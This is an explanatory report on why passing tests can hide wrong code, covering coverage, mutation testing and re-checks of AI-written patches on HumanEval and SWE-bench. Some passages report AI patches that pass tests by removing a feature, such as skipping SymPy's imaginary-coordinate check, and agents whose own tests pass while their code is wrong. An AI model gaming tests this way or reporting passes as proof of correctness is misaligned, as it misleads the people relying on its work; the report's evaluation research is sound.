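Passing tests can hide a wrong calculation if it gives the right answers for the inputs tested. Suppose a function calculates hire charges at £10 an hour. Members should get 10% off, but the function takes off £10. One test checks that a non-member pays £30 for three hours, and another checks that a member pays £90 for ten hours. Both pass, and together they run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. But the function charges a member £10 for two hours, when the price should be £18, and nothing for one hour, when it should be £9.

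A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty line with an input that makes the line go wrong, the error reaches the output, and something compares the output with the right answer. Coverage measures only whether the line ran, so a suite that called this function and ignored the result would also score 100%. Coverage also can't reveal the fault with late returns, because the tool has no code for them that the tests could miss.

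### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing comes closer to measuring whether tests check anything. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The two tests of the pricing function would give the following results on three typical mutants.

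| Change to the function | What the tests find |
| --- | --- |
| `10 * hours` becomes `10 + hours` | Non-member, 3 hours: £13 instead of £30 |
| `if member` becomes `if not member` | Non-member, 3 hours: £20 instead of £30 |
| `price - 10` becomes `price + 10` | Member, 10 hours: £110 instead of £90 |

Mutation testing checks whether a suite catches small faults deliberately added to a program. It can expose a suite that runs the code but ignores the results, a weakness that coverage misses. It also helps with choosing tests. Liu and colleagues reduced their extended version of HumanEval to about 16 tests per task, with similar effectiveness. They selected tests based on which added faults each one caught, which branches it covered and which wrong AI answers it had caught.

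The two tests kill all three mutants, but the function is still wrong. Mutation testing uses the existing program as its standard and measures whether the tests detect changes to it. Any existing fault that the tests miss is therefore part of the standard.

The mutation score is also hard to interpret because some mutants behave exactly like the original. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is 10 or more does the same thing, so no test can kill it. No automatic method can identify all such mutants, and checking them by hand is slow.

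### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to test how well a suite's coverage indicates its ability to detect faults. They studied five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They made 31,000 suites by drawing tests at random from the ones the developers had written, with 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. For each suite, they measured three types of coverage and the share of mutants it detected. To make this feasible, they assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent to the original program, which excluded 35% of the mutants in one program.

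Across suites of different sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the suite with more coverage always kills more. But larger suites have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero, and for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter types of coverage hardly changed the results. The paper recommends using coverage to find code that needs more testing, but not as a target for quality.

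Other researchers disputed the method. In a study at the same conference that compared a few hundred Java projects with one another, coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed. Holmes himself later joined a critique, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* by Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), which argues that random suites of a fixed size are a poor model of testing. Developers write tests to exercise particular behaviour rather than to reach a set number, so size and coverage grow together, and holding one constant necessarily weakens the measured effect of the other.

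Studies of real faults that use the same design can also have too little variation in their results for any measure of test quality to correlate strongly with fault detection. In one example from the critique, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a certain fault. A random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure of quality could reach a correlation of only about 0.56.

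The critique therefore replaced correlations with a simulation of how someone might choose tests. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, the researchers built suites by adding a test only if it increased coverage, or only if it killed another mutant. Both methods detected more faults than random suites of equal size. Coverage did at least as well as mutation until there was no more code to cover. After that, adding tests that killed more mutants detected more faults. The simulation seems a better guide to practice than the correlations, and its results are compatible with the 2014 paper's advice. Raising coverage is a sensible way to choose the next test, but a suite with full coverage can still lack the tests needed to detect remaining faults.

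Zhao and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis for tests written by AI. They gave the faulty and repaired versions of 318 functions to 11 language models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models wrote 101,123 tests. When the models worked from the repaired code, coverage was useful for comparing them, as those with higher average branch coverage also tended to kill more mutants (a correlation of 0.82). Among suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. Unlike in the 2014 results, the number of tests made little difference.

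When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage no longer reliably indicated whether the tests would find the fault. Mutation testing couldn't be used at all, because it requires a suite that passes on the current code, which excludes any test that exposes the fault. The shop owner's AI system likewise wrote tests for code that may already be wrong, so the fact that they all pass with 100% coverage is weak evidence that her bills are right.

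### What a run can and can't verify

The table sets out what the owner can learn by running her tool, assuming that she looks at the result.

| A run can show that | It can't show that |
| --- | --- |
| The tool starts and finishes on this computer today | It will do so on another server, on the night the clocks change or with 20,000 stored bookings |
| It handles this input without crashing | It handles other inputs, or that its answer to this one is right |
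| It reproduces this known answer, such as £20 for two hours | It is right where nobody knows the answer, as with the July takings |
| It responds in half a second here, with one user | Its average response time is acceptable over all runs |
| One customer can book the last bicycle | Two customers can't both book it at once |
| It does everything the tests ask for | The tests ask for everything she wants, such as charges for late returns |
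| The tests executed every line | The tests checked what every line did |
| It gives this reply to this visitor | The reply would be the same if the private data were different |

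## How often does code that passed its tests turn out to be wrong?

To measure how common hidden faults are, researchers take code that has passed its tests and check it again more strictly. They may run extra tests, compare the code with a reference solution or ask an expert to read it. The second check has rejected from 1% to nearly 90% of the passing code, depending on the study. The studies differed in what they checked and what they counted as wrong, so a figure means little without the method behind it.

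### Early repair tools

The problem predates AI systems that write code on request. In automated program repair, software searches for a change that fixes a fault in an existing program. Early tools tried many small edits, ran the test suite after each one, and kept an edit if every test passed. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", because passing the tests doesn't establish that it is correct.

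In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined patches that automated repair tools had produced. Some hadn't really passed their tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 33 studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports that some test set-ups checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output, and that in one the program under repair helped determine whether its own tests passed. Most of the patches that did pass amounted to deleting the feature that contained the fault, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025). For example, a program that no longer saves files will pass a test that checks only that it doesn't crash while saving one.

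In 2015, Martinez and colleagues read 84 patches that had passed the tests for faulty Java programs and judged only 11 of them correct. Smith and colleagues found that year that tests withheld from the repair tool helped to expose bad patches. Patches by novice programmers had the same weakness.

These rates don't apply directly to current AI systems, because most AI benchmarks keep the tests hidden. The old tools used the tests to search for any code that would pass, so false passes were to be expected.

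### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

In 2023, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find out how many incorrect benchmark answers pass the tests. It automatically adds tests to an existing benchmark, and they applied it to HumanEval.

EvalPlus starts by prompting ChatGPT for about 30 test inputs per task. The prompt includes the reference solution, a few existing tests, and a request for interesting new inputs. A language model helps because some tasks accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce. But generating thousands of inputs with ChatGPT would be slow and expensive.

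The tool therefore generates more inputs from these seeds itself. It picks one, changes it slightly, adds the result to the pool and picks again. The change depends on the type of data, which is why Liu and colleagues call the method type-aware mutation. A whole number goes up or down by one. A list may lose an item, repeat one or have one altered, so [6, 8, 1] might become [6, 8, 8, 1] or [6, 9, 1]. This differs from mutation testing, which changes the program. Liu and colleagues aimed to generate 1,000 more inputs for each task within an hour.

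Some of the new inputs make no sense for the task. If a task concerns positive numbers, −3 has no right answer, so two correct programs may treat it differently. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers wrote contracts (short checks such as `assert n > 0`), and the tool discarded any input that failed one.

Finally, EvalPlus runs the AI system's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the results. This makes the reference solution the oracle, so any fault in it would produce wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled an edge case such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The date-checking solution rejected 31 December because it lacked a pair of brackets, and no original test had exposed this. The researchers rewrote all 164 solutions before using them.

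The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 figure overstates how thorough the original was, because four tasks, such as adding two numbers, came with more than 100 random tests each. Without those, the average was 7.3.

Liu and colleagues then re-tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. The largest fall was 19.3% of the original score when they drew one answer at random per task, and 28.9% when a model had a hundred attempts. The table shows scores for five of the models with one answer per task, converted from the published percentages into numbers of tasks. These scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced all five.

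| Model | Passed the original tests | Also passed the new tests | False passes as a share of passes | False passes as a share of wrong programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 12% | 24% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 6% | 13% |
| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 19% | 8% |

The last two columns give the share of passing programs that were wrong, which indicates how far to trust a pass, and the share of wrong programs that passed, which indicates how good the tests are. About one in seven of GPT-4's passing programs was wrong. The larger suite showed that 39 of GPT-4's programs were wrong, and the original tests had passed 20 of them. CodeGen-16B, a much weaker model, wrote 120 wrong programs, of which only 10 had passed. This is probably because a weak model's mistakes are often serious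 enough for a few tests to catch, while a stronger model's remaining mistakes tend to occur in unusual cases. The same test suite can therefore catch a smaller share of wrong programs as the models writing them improve.

The new tests also changed some rankings. ChatGPT had led Phind-CodeLlama by three tasks and tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama, but it fell behind both on the larger suite. The margins are small (ChatGPT finished six tasks behind Phind-CodeLlama), so the reversal is weak evidence about which model was better in general. It does show that false passes don't affect all models equally, and that a comparison based on too few tests can rank models in the wrong order.

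The programs in HumanEval are single functions, and a tool can generate hundreds of inputs for a function that takes, say, two lists. Changes to large existing software are harder to re-check because the inputs may include files, databases and settings.

### Re-checking repairs to real software

SWE-bench is the standard benchmark for such changes. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives the AI system an issue (a written fault report or change request) and a copy of the project from before the developers dealt with it. The system returns a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the developers wrote. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and should pass with the patch. OpenAI later paid 93 developers to remove tasks with unsuitable tests, which left 500 tasks known as SWE-bench Verified.

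Wang and colleagues re-checked, in three stages, the 877 patches with which three AI tools had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. To save time, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made their own fix, so the first stage was to run the projects' other existing test files too. This showed that 68 patches, or 7.8%, broke something. One made Django unable to read session data in an older format, which a test in another file would have caught. This stage alone lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

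The researchers next looked for differences that no existing test would show. If the reference solution is right and a patch is wrong, the two must behave differently on some input. Their tool, PatchDiff, traces which functions of the project lead to the changed code, then shows a language model both patches and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each candidate test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests whose results vary by chance. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%, and the projects' own tests had missed 215 of these. Two general-purpose test generators, tried on 133 of the patches, found no differences.

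A difference isn't necessarily an error, so in the final stage the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the tests and the surrounding code. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behavior where the patches differed.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 did what the issue asked but broke something else, and 6 fixed only part of the problem. Another 3 contained unrelated changes that did harm, and 2 had plain coding errors that no test had reached. One of the damaging patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting switched off, creating an ordinary point in SymPy failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The developers fixed how SymPy recognizes imaginary numbers. The AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, removing a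 feature to stop the error, as many of the patches from 2015 had done. Ordinary points worked again and the tests passed, but SymPy now also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

The most common source of difference, in 47% of the 77 patches, was that the patch and the reference solution made the same change in slightly different ways. In 27%, the AI tool changed something the developers had left alone, and in only 5% it left out a change they had made. Extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

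Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, and that these had inflated the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues caution that this extrapolation depends on the sample being typical. The estimate also counts only the patches that were certainly wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true rate for these tools may lie anywhere between the two figures. More testing wouldn't narrow the range, because classifying the undecided patches requires knowing what the developers wanted.

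### Mistakes in reading the test results

*UTBoost* (2025) re-checked patches from two subsets of SWE-bench, Verified and Lite, mainly by having a language model read the issue and the project's code and write more tests. The study found 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. It also found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests, even though the 93 developers had already reviewed that set by hand.

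Thin tests were one cause, and misread test results were another. SWE-bench uses a program called a parser to read the log of a test run and record which tests passed, and *UTBoost* reports errors in more than 54% of the parser's records. Correcting the parser changed the verdict on 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, according to Wu and colleagues. Some of the 345 patches may therefore have been counted as passing only because the benchmark misread their results. Together, the corrections and new tests changed 40.9% of the rankings in Lite and 24.4% in Verified.

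### Planting plausible mistakes

The largest re-check of this kind is SWE-ABS, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026. They collected the 11,041 patches that the 30 highest-ranked coding agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. They then used the language model GPT-5 to write stricter tests for every task.

The first stage focuses on code that the original tests miss. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests, then writes new tests covering as many edge cases as it can. It loosens any that depend on incidental details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a tool finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and checks which of these the tests still don't run. GPT-5 adds tests for those lines.

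In the second stage, GPT-5 tries to write up to two wrong patches per task that look like reasonable fixes and pass the tests. This is a form of mutation testing, except that each fault is a mistake a programmer might make. Language models then cast three votes on whether each patch behaves differently from the reference solution. If it does and still passes, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a patch is a correct alternative but fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test responsible.

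One such fault was in Astropy, an astronomy library that reads data files in which the word NO marks a missing value. To resolve the issue, a patch had to make the library accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The planted patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests covered only the first two.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the average fall was 16.5 points, which suggests that tasks that are difficult for AI systems can have equally weak tests.

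Most of the effect came from having a language model write more tests. The first batch exposed at least one bad patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised the number only to 198, while using planted faults to check more carefully what the code did raised it to 251.

The researchers then examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and most of the rest to smaller slips such as mishandling an empty value. One of the patches with wrong logic concerned a button in Django's administration pages that saves a copy of a record as a new one. Django had been showing the button to people with permission to change records, but according to the issue, it should have been shown to people with permission to add them. The agent's patch required both permissions, so people who could add records but not change them still couldn't see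 it.

These examples are convincing, but the overall rate deserves some caution. Tests written with the reference solution in view can require features specific to that solution. When the researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, they found this fault in 53 and corrected those tests before calculating the main result. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, at least 15% of the total, so the finding doesn't depend on the corrections. But their classification of the 100 patches had no category for "acceptable after all" or "can't tell". Wang and colleagues, who did have such categories, left two thirds of the patches they read undecided.

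### Did Django have to accept a number as a password?

The Django task that opens Yu and colleagues' paper shows how hard it can be to say whether a rejected patch is wrong. As described earlier, 25 patches failed once a new test used a number as the database password.

The 25 patches could be called wrong because somebody might enter the password 123456 in the settings without quotation marks. The reference solution would still work because it converts the password to text, but the patches would produce an error.

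However, the issue, as the paper summarizes it, covers only the new method of starting the program and passing on the password. It doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. The method rejects numbers, but that doesn't mean Django must allow them. The only sign that numbers are permitted is one conversion in the developers' code. The new test therefore seems to have added a requirement. The requirement is sensible, and many developers would welcome the conversion, but "wrong" is a strong word for a patch that omits it.

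But Yu and colleagues classed a similar test for pytest, a testing tool, as too strict and corrected it. The issue was a crash when pytest displayed a certain kind of data. The developers' fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and one of the new tests required that limit. Both tests enforced a detail that appears in the reference solution but not in the issue, but omitting the conversion can cause an error for some user, while a longer line of text harms nobody.

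The 25 patches are about 1% of those that SWE-ABS rejected, so reclassifying them would barely change the total. It matters more how many of the other rejections rest on similar judgements. OpenAI has found tests that require a specific implementation even among the benchmark's original tests.

### When an AI system also writes the tests

In all these studies, the code had first passed tests written by people. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which language models wrote both the patches and a set of tests. The researchers then ran hidden tests on every patch that had passed the AI-written tests.

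With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the AI-written tests (22%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) did. The system then revised its patches in response to the AI-written tests, as an agent does when it keeps working until all the tests pass.

| | Passed AI-written tests | Also passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first attempt | 229 | 179 | 50 |
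| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, first attempt | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 |

For each model, revision increased the number of patches that passed the AI-written tests by 22, but only 8 or 9 of the increase were good patches, and the rest were false passes. Both models are old, and Wu and colleagues warn against concluding that every way of revising code against tests makes it worse. Still, the result fits the bicycle shop example, where the code and the AI-written tests had the same gap.

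### What the people in charge of a project would accept

Another way to re-check a patch is to ask a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the project, whether they would merge the patch, or accept it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, did this with pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes, in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and said whether they would merge each one.

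Maintainers sometimes disagree about what good code is, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches for the same kind of task, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided its acceptance rates for AI models by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's work on 34% of tasks, METR reported 50%, meaning they accepted it half as often as the human work.

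After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers' decisions than by the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Maintainers also reject code that works, so this finding doesn't mean that half of the passing code was wrong. They gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had faults of their own, and some broke other parts of the project. Most of the rest were rejected for quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests and still failed at their main purpose. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change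 was that tasks that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 was notably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Many of the AI patches that maintainers rejected needed more than minor tidying. METR checked this by also counting a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the AI models again scored only about half as high as they had on the automatic tests.

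In METR's study, each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally hear the maintainer's objections and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Newer models may also do better. The study used three projects and one way of running the models. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their software. METR also found what it considers weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, since the result depends on which models are included.

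METR asked the reviewers to ignore missing tests, although maintainers normally expect developers to submit tests with a change, so the reviewers were probably too lenient in this respect.

### A benchmark that builds in the review

Hiring maintainers to read every patch is too expensive for routine use. The benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* is designed to capture their judgement in advance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers prepare tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Patches must pass hidden tests and meet criteria that a maintainer wrote. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, these criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

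Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some criteria are "blocking", and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. The rest count towards a weighted score. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on version 1.1. Weaker models' scores fell further, from 47.5% to 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 50.0% to 23.9% for SWE-2. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

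So even the best model earns about half of the available marks when the standard is a change that a maintainer would accept. But the share of marks lost isn't the rate of false passes, because a model can lose marks when its patch fails the tests, works but is badly written, or meets only some of the lesser criteria. The drop in scores between versions doesn't measure the effect of stricter grading either, since the tasks also became harder.

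### Why the rates differ

The studies that report how often passing code is wrong can be compared, as long as the reader accounts for the middle column.

| Code that had passed | Second check | Share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84 patches by early repair tools (Martinez and colleagues) | Researchers read the patches | 87% |
| GPT-4's answers to HumanEval (Liu and colleagues) | Hundreds more tests per task | 14% |
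| 877 patches by three AI tools (Wang and colleagues) | All of the projects' own tests | 7.8% |
| The same 877 patches | Generated tests, then a reading of a sample | About 11%, counting only certain errors |
| 11,041 patches by 30 coding agents (Yu and colleagues) | The extra tests from *UTBoost* | 1% |
| The same 11,041 patches | The extra tests from SWE-ABS | 19.8% |
| Patches by five AI models (METR) | Maintainers decide whether to accept them | About half, after adjustment |

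The two rows for the 11,041 patches differ only in the second check. Yu and colleagues ran both sets of extra tests on the same code, and one rejected 105 patches while the other rejected 2,184. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that the code was good or that the second check was weak. A high rate may mean that the tests were too strict. Wu and colleagues point out that when researchers add tests to a fixed set of patches, the number that pass can only stay the same or fall. A strict enough suite will therefore always produce a high rejection rate. Whether the extra rejections are justified depends on whether the new tests check only for what the specification requires.

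Much of the remaining difference between studies comes from how they define "wrong". Liu and colleagues could use a narrow definition because a HumanEval function either returns the right value or doesn't. An issue in a real project specifies the correct behaviour less fully, so Wang and colleagues had to put most of the patches they read in a third category besides right and wrong. METR's maintainers judged whether they wanted the code. People also disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 repair patches, with five developers judging each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

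The rate also depends on the model and the task. The early repair tools searched for anything that passed, and most of what they found was wrong. In the five HumanEval examples above, the share of a language model's passes that were false ranged from 6% to 19%, although all the models faced the same tests. A rate for one model in 2023 or 2025 is therefore a poor guide to a model from late 2026. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks of a given difficulty, but people also give them larger tasks, and the mistakes that remain may be harder for tests to catch.

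Evidence up to 2025 suggests that between one in ten and one in five patches that passed tests written by experienced developers for a real project still had a functional fault. The rate is quite uncertain for patches that addressed vaguely described issues. None of the studies checked specifically for security faults or examined programs that a non-programmer had accepted after trying them by hand, which usually checks much less than a project's test suite does.

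## Can the tests themselves be wrong?

Any re-check of passing code relies on a second standard for correct behavior, which can also be wrong. Benchmarks have included incorrect tests that experienced developers wrote and other experts approved. When an AI system writes tests for its own code, a single misunderstanding can cause errors in both the code and the tests.

### Tests that experts wrote and approved

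OpenAI screened the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for unsuitable tests, with three engineers reviewing each candidate task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-checked every problem they raised. They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the best model or person.

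The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which accepts only one way of writing the solution. One task was to fix pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, because it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that show what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports it. A patch without a function of that name fails even if it draws the diagrams correctly, because Python stops with an error before running any of the tests in the file.

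Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the task description doesn't ask for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. It was missing a solution. If a is 17 × 17 and p is 17, a leaves no remainder, and neither does any power of 0, so x = 0 should be on the list. The developers fixed this along with two other problems in the same function, and their tests cover all three. The task description covers only the missing zero, so models often made exactly the repair it asked for and failed. (The test that tried a number as Django's database password, from SWE-ABS, is arguably a wide test too.)

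About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so few of them are likely to have tests that reject correct work. The 16% is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks of this kind that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the description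 for some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. A pass on such a task may show that the model memorized the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project's code before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI explains that a project's developers write tests to validate one particular change, often after a long discussion with whoever proposed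 it, rather than to define what every possible solution must do.

Narrow tests, wide tests and misleading descriptions appeared again. Some tests were also too thin to catch incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and thin tests let incomplete work pass. SWE-ABS, which looked specifically for thin tests, exposed bad patches in half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks.

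Models can still pass a "broken" task. If thin tests are left out, the engineers' figures imply that about 25% of the tasks had tests or descriptions that could make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed some tasks that the engineers thought unfair, whether by guessing the missing detail, working it out from the surrounding code or remembering it.

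### Why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches

A METR study in which maintainers judged AI-written patches seems to contradict OpenAI. Besides patches that had passed the tests, the maintainers reviewed 31 that had failed, covering 27 issues. A maintainer would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues (3.7%).

OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected a good patch that an AI model actually wrote. An unfair test can still correctly reject a particular patch if the patch also has a real fault. METR also required a good patch to be fit to merge, so it didn't count a working but clumsy patch as wrongly rejected, even if the patch had failed only because it didn't use the expected function name.

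The samples differ too. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and such tasks are more likely to have unfair tests. METR's tasks came from three projects, and OpenAI's examples came from others. METR's models also included some as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which must have failed many fair tasks because they were too hard for it. With only 27 issues, finding one case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%, by the standard calculation.

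*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The study audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents that is built much like SWE-bench. Two AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined every assertion in the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. An assertion is a line that states what must be true, such as that a function returns 3. When either system suspected that an assertion was unfair, both wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix.

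By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. For a sample of 512 tasks, the researchers compared the audit's verdicts with a small model's results from eight attempts at each task. The audit judged 74% of the tasks the model never solved to be flawed beyond repair, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The AI systems were probably somewhat too strict, since two of the researchers, who hadn't seen the verdicts, both agreed with them on only 33 of 45 suspect assertions. But human annotators' labels in another study show nearly the same contrast, 61% against 21%. The rate of flawed tests can therefore be high among the tasks that o3 kept failing and low among METR's.

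### Tests that an AI system writes for its own code

Benchmark tests at least come from people who didn't write the program under test. A coding agent usually writes its own tests, so the same misreading of a request can end up in both the program and its tests. Suppose the owner of the bicycle hire shop asks for a rule that every tenth hire is free. The agent takes this to mean that ten paid hires earn a free one, so the tool charges for the tenth hire and gives away the eleventh. The agent then writes two tests, one expecting the tenth hire to cost £10 and the other expecting the eleventh to cost nothing, and both pass.

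These tests would have caught a counting error that made the twelfth hire free, because the code's output would not have matched the system's own reading of the rule. They can't catch a mistake in the reading itself. The tests cover the requirement the owner stated, but their expected answers are wrong.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well passing an agent's own tests indicates that its code is correct. The benchmark, published in October, has 73 tasks, each developing one software feature in 2 to 10 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a written specification that includes the names and error messages it must use, and it builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests grade every stage, but the agent never learns the results. The study evaluated ten agents, running models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

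The last tests the agent ran on its own work passed in 73.8% of stages. The table shows how those stages did on the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

| Stages | Passed the hidden tests |
| --- | --- |
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's own tests passed at the end | 52.7% |
| Agent's own tests failed at the end | 45.2% |
| Own tests passed, and the previous stage was sound | 71.3% |
| Own tests passed, but the previous stage was faulty | 24.5% |

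The first two rows are almost the same. A pass on the agent's own tests multiplied the odds that the stage was right by only about 1.1, because roughly 70% of the faulty stages also ended with a pass. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed the hidden tests about as often in stages where its own tests had passed (68.6%) as in those where they had failed (68.1%).

An agent's own tests may still have improved its code a good deal. When a test reveals a fault, the agent normally fixes the fault and runs the test again, so the faults left at the end are mostly ones its tests can't detect. Someone who sees only the final pass therefore learns very little from it.

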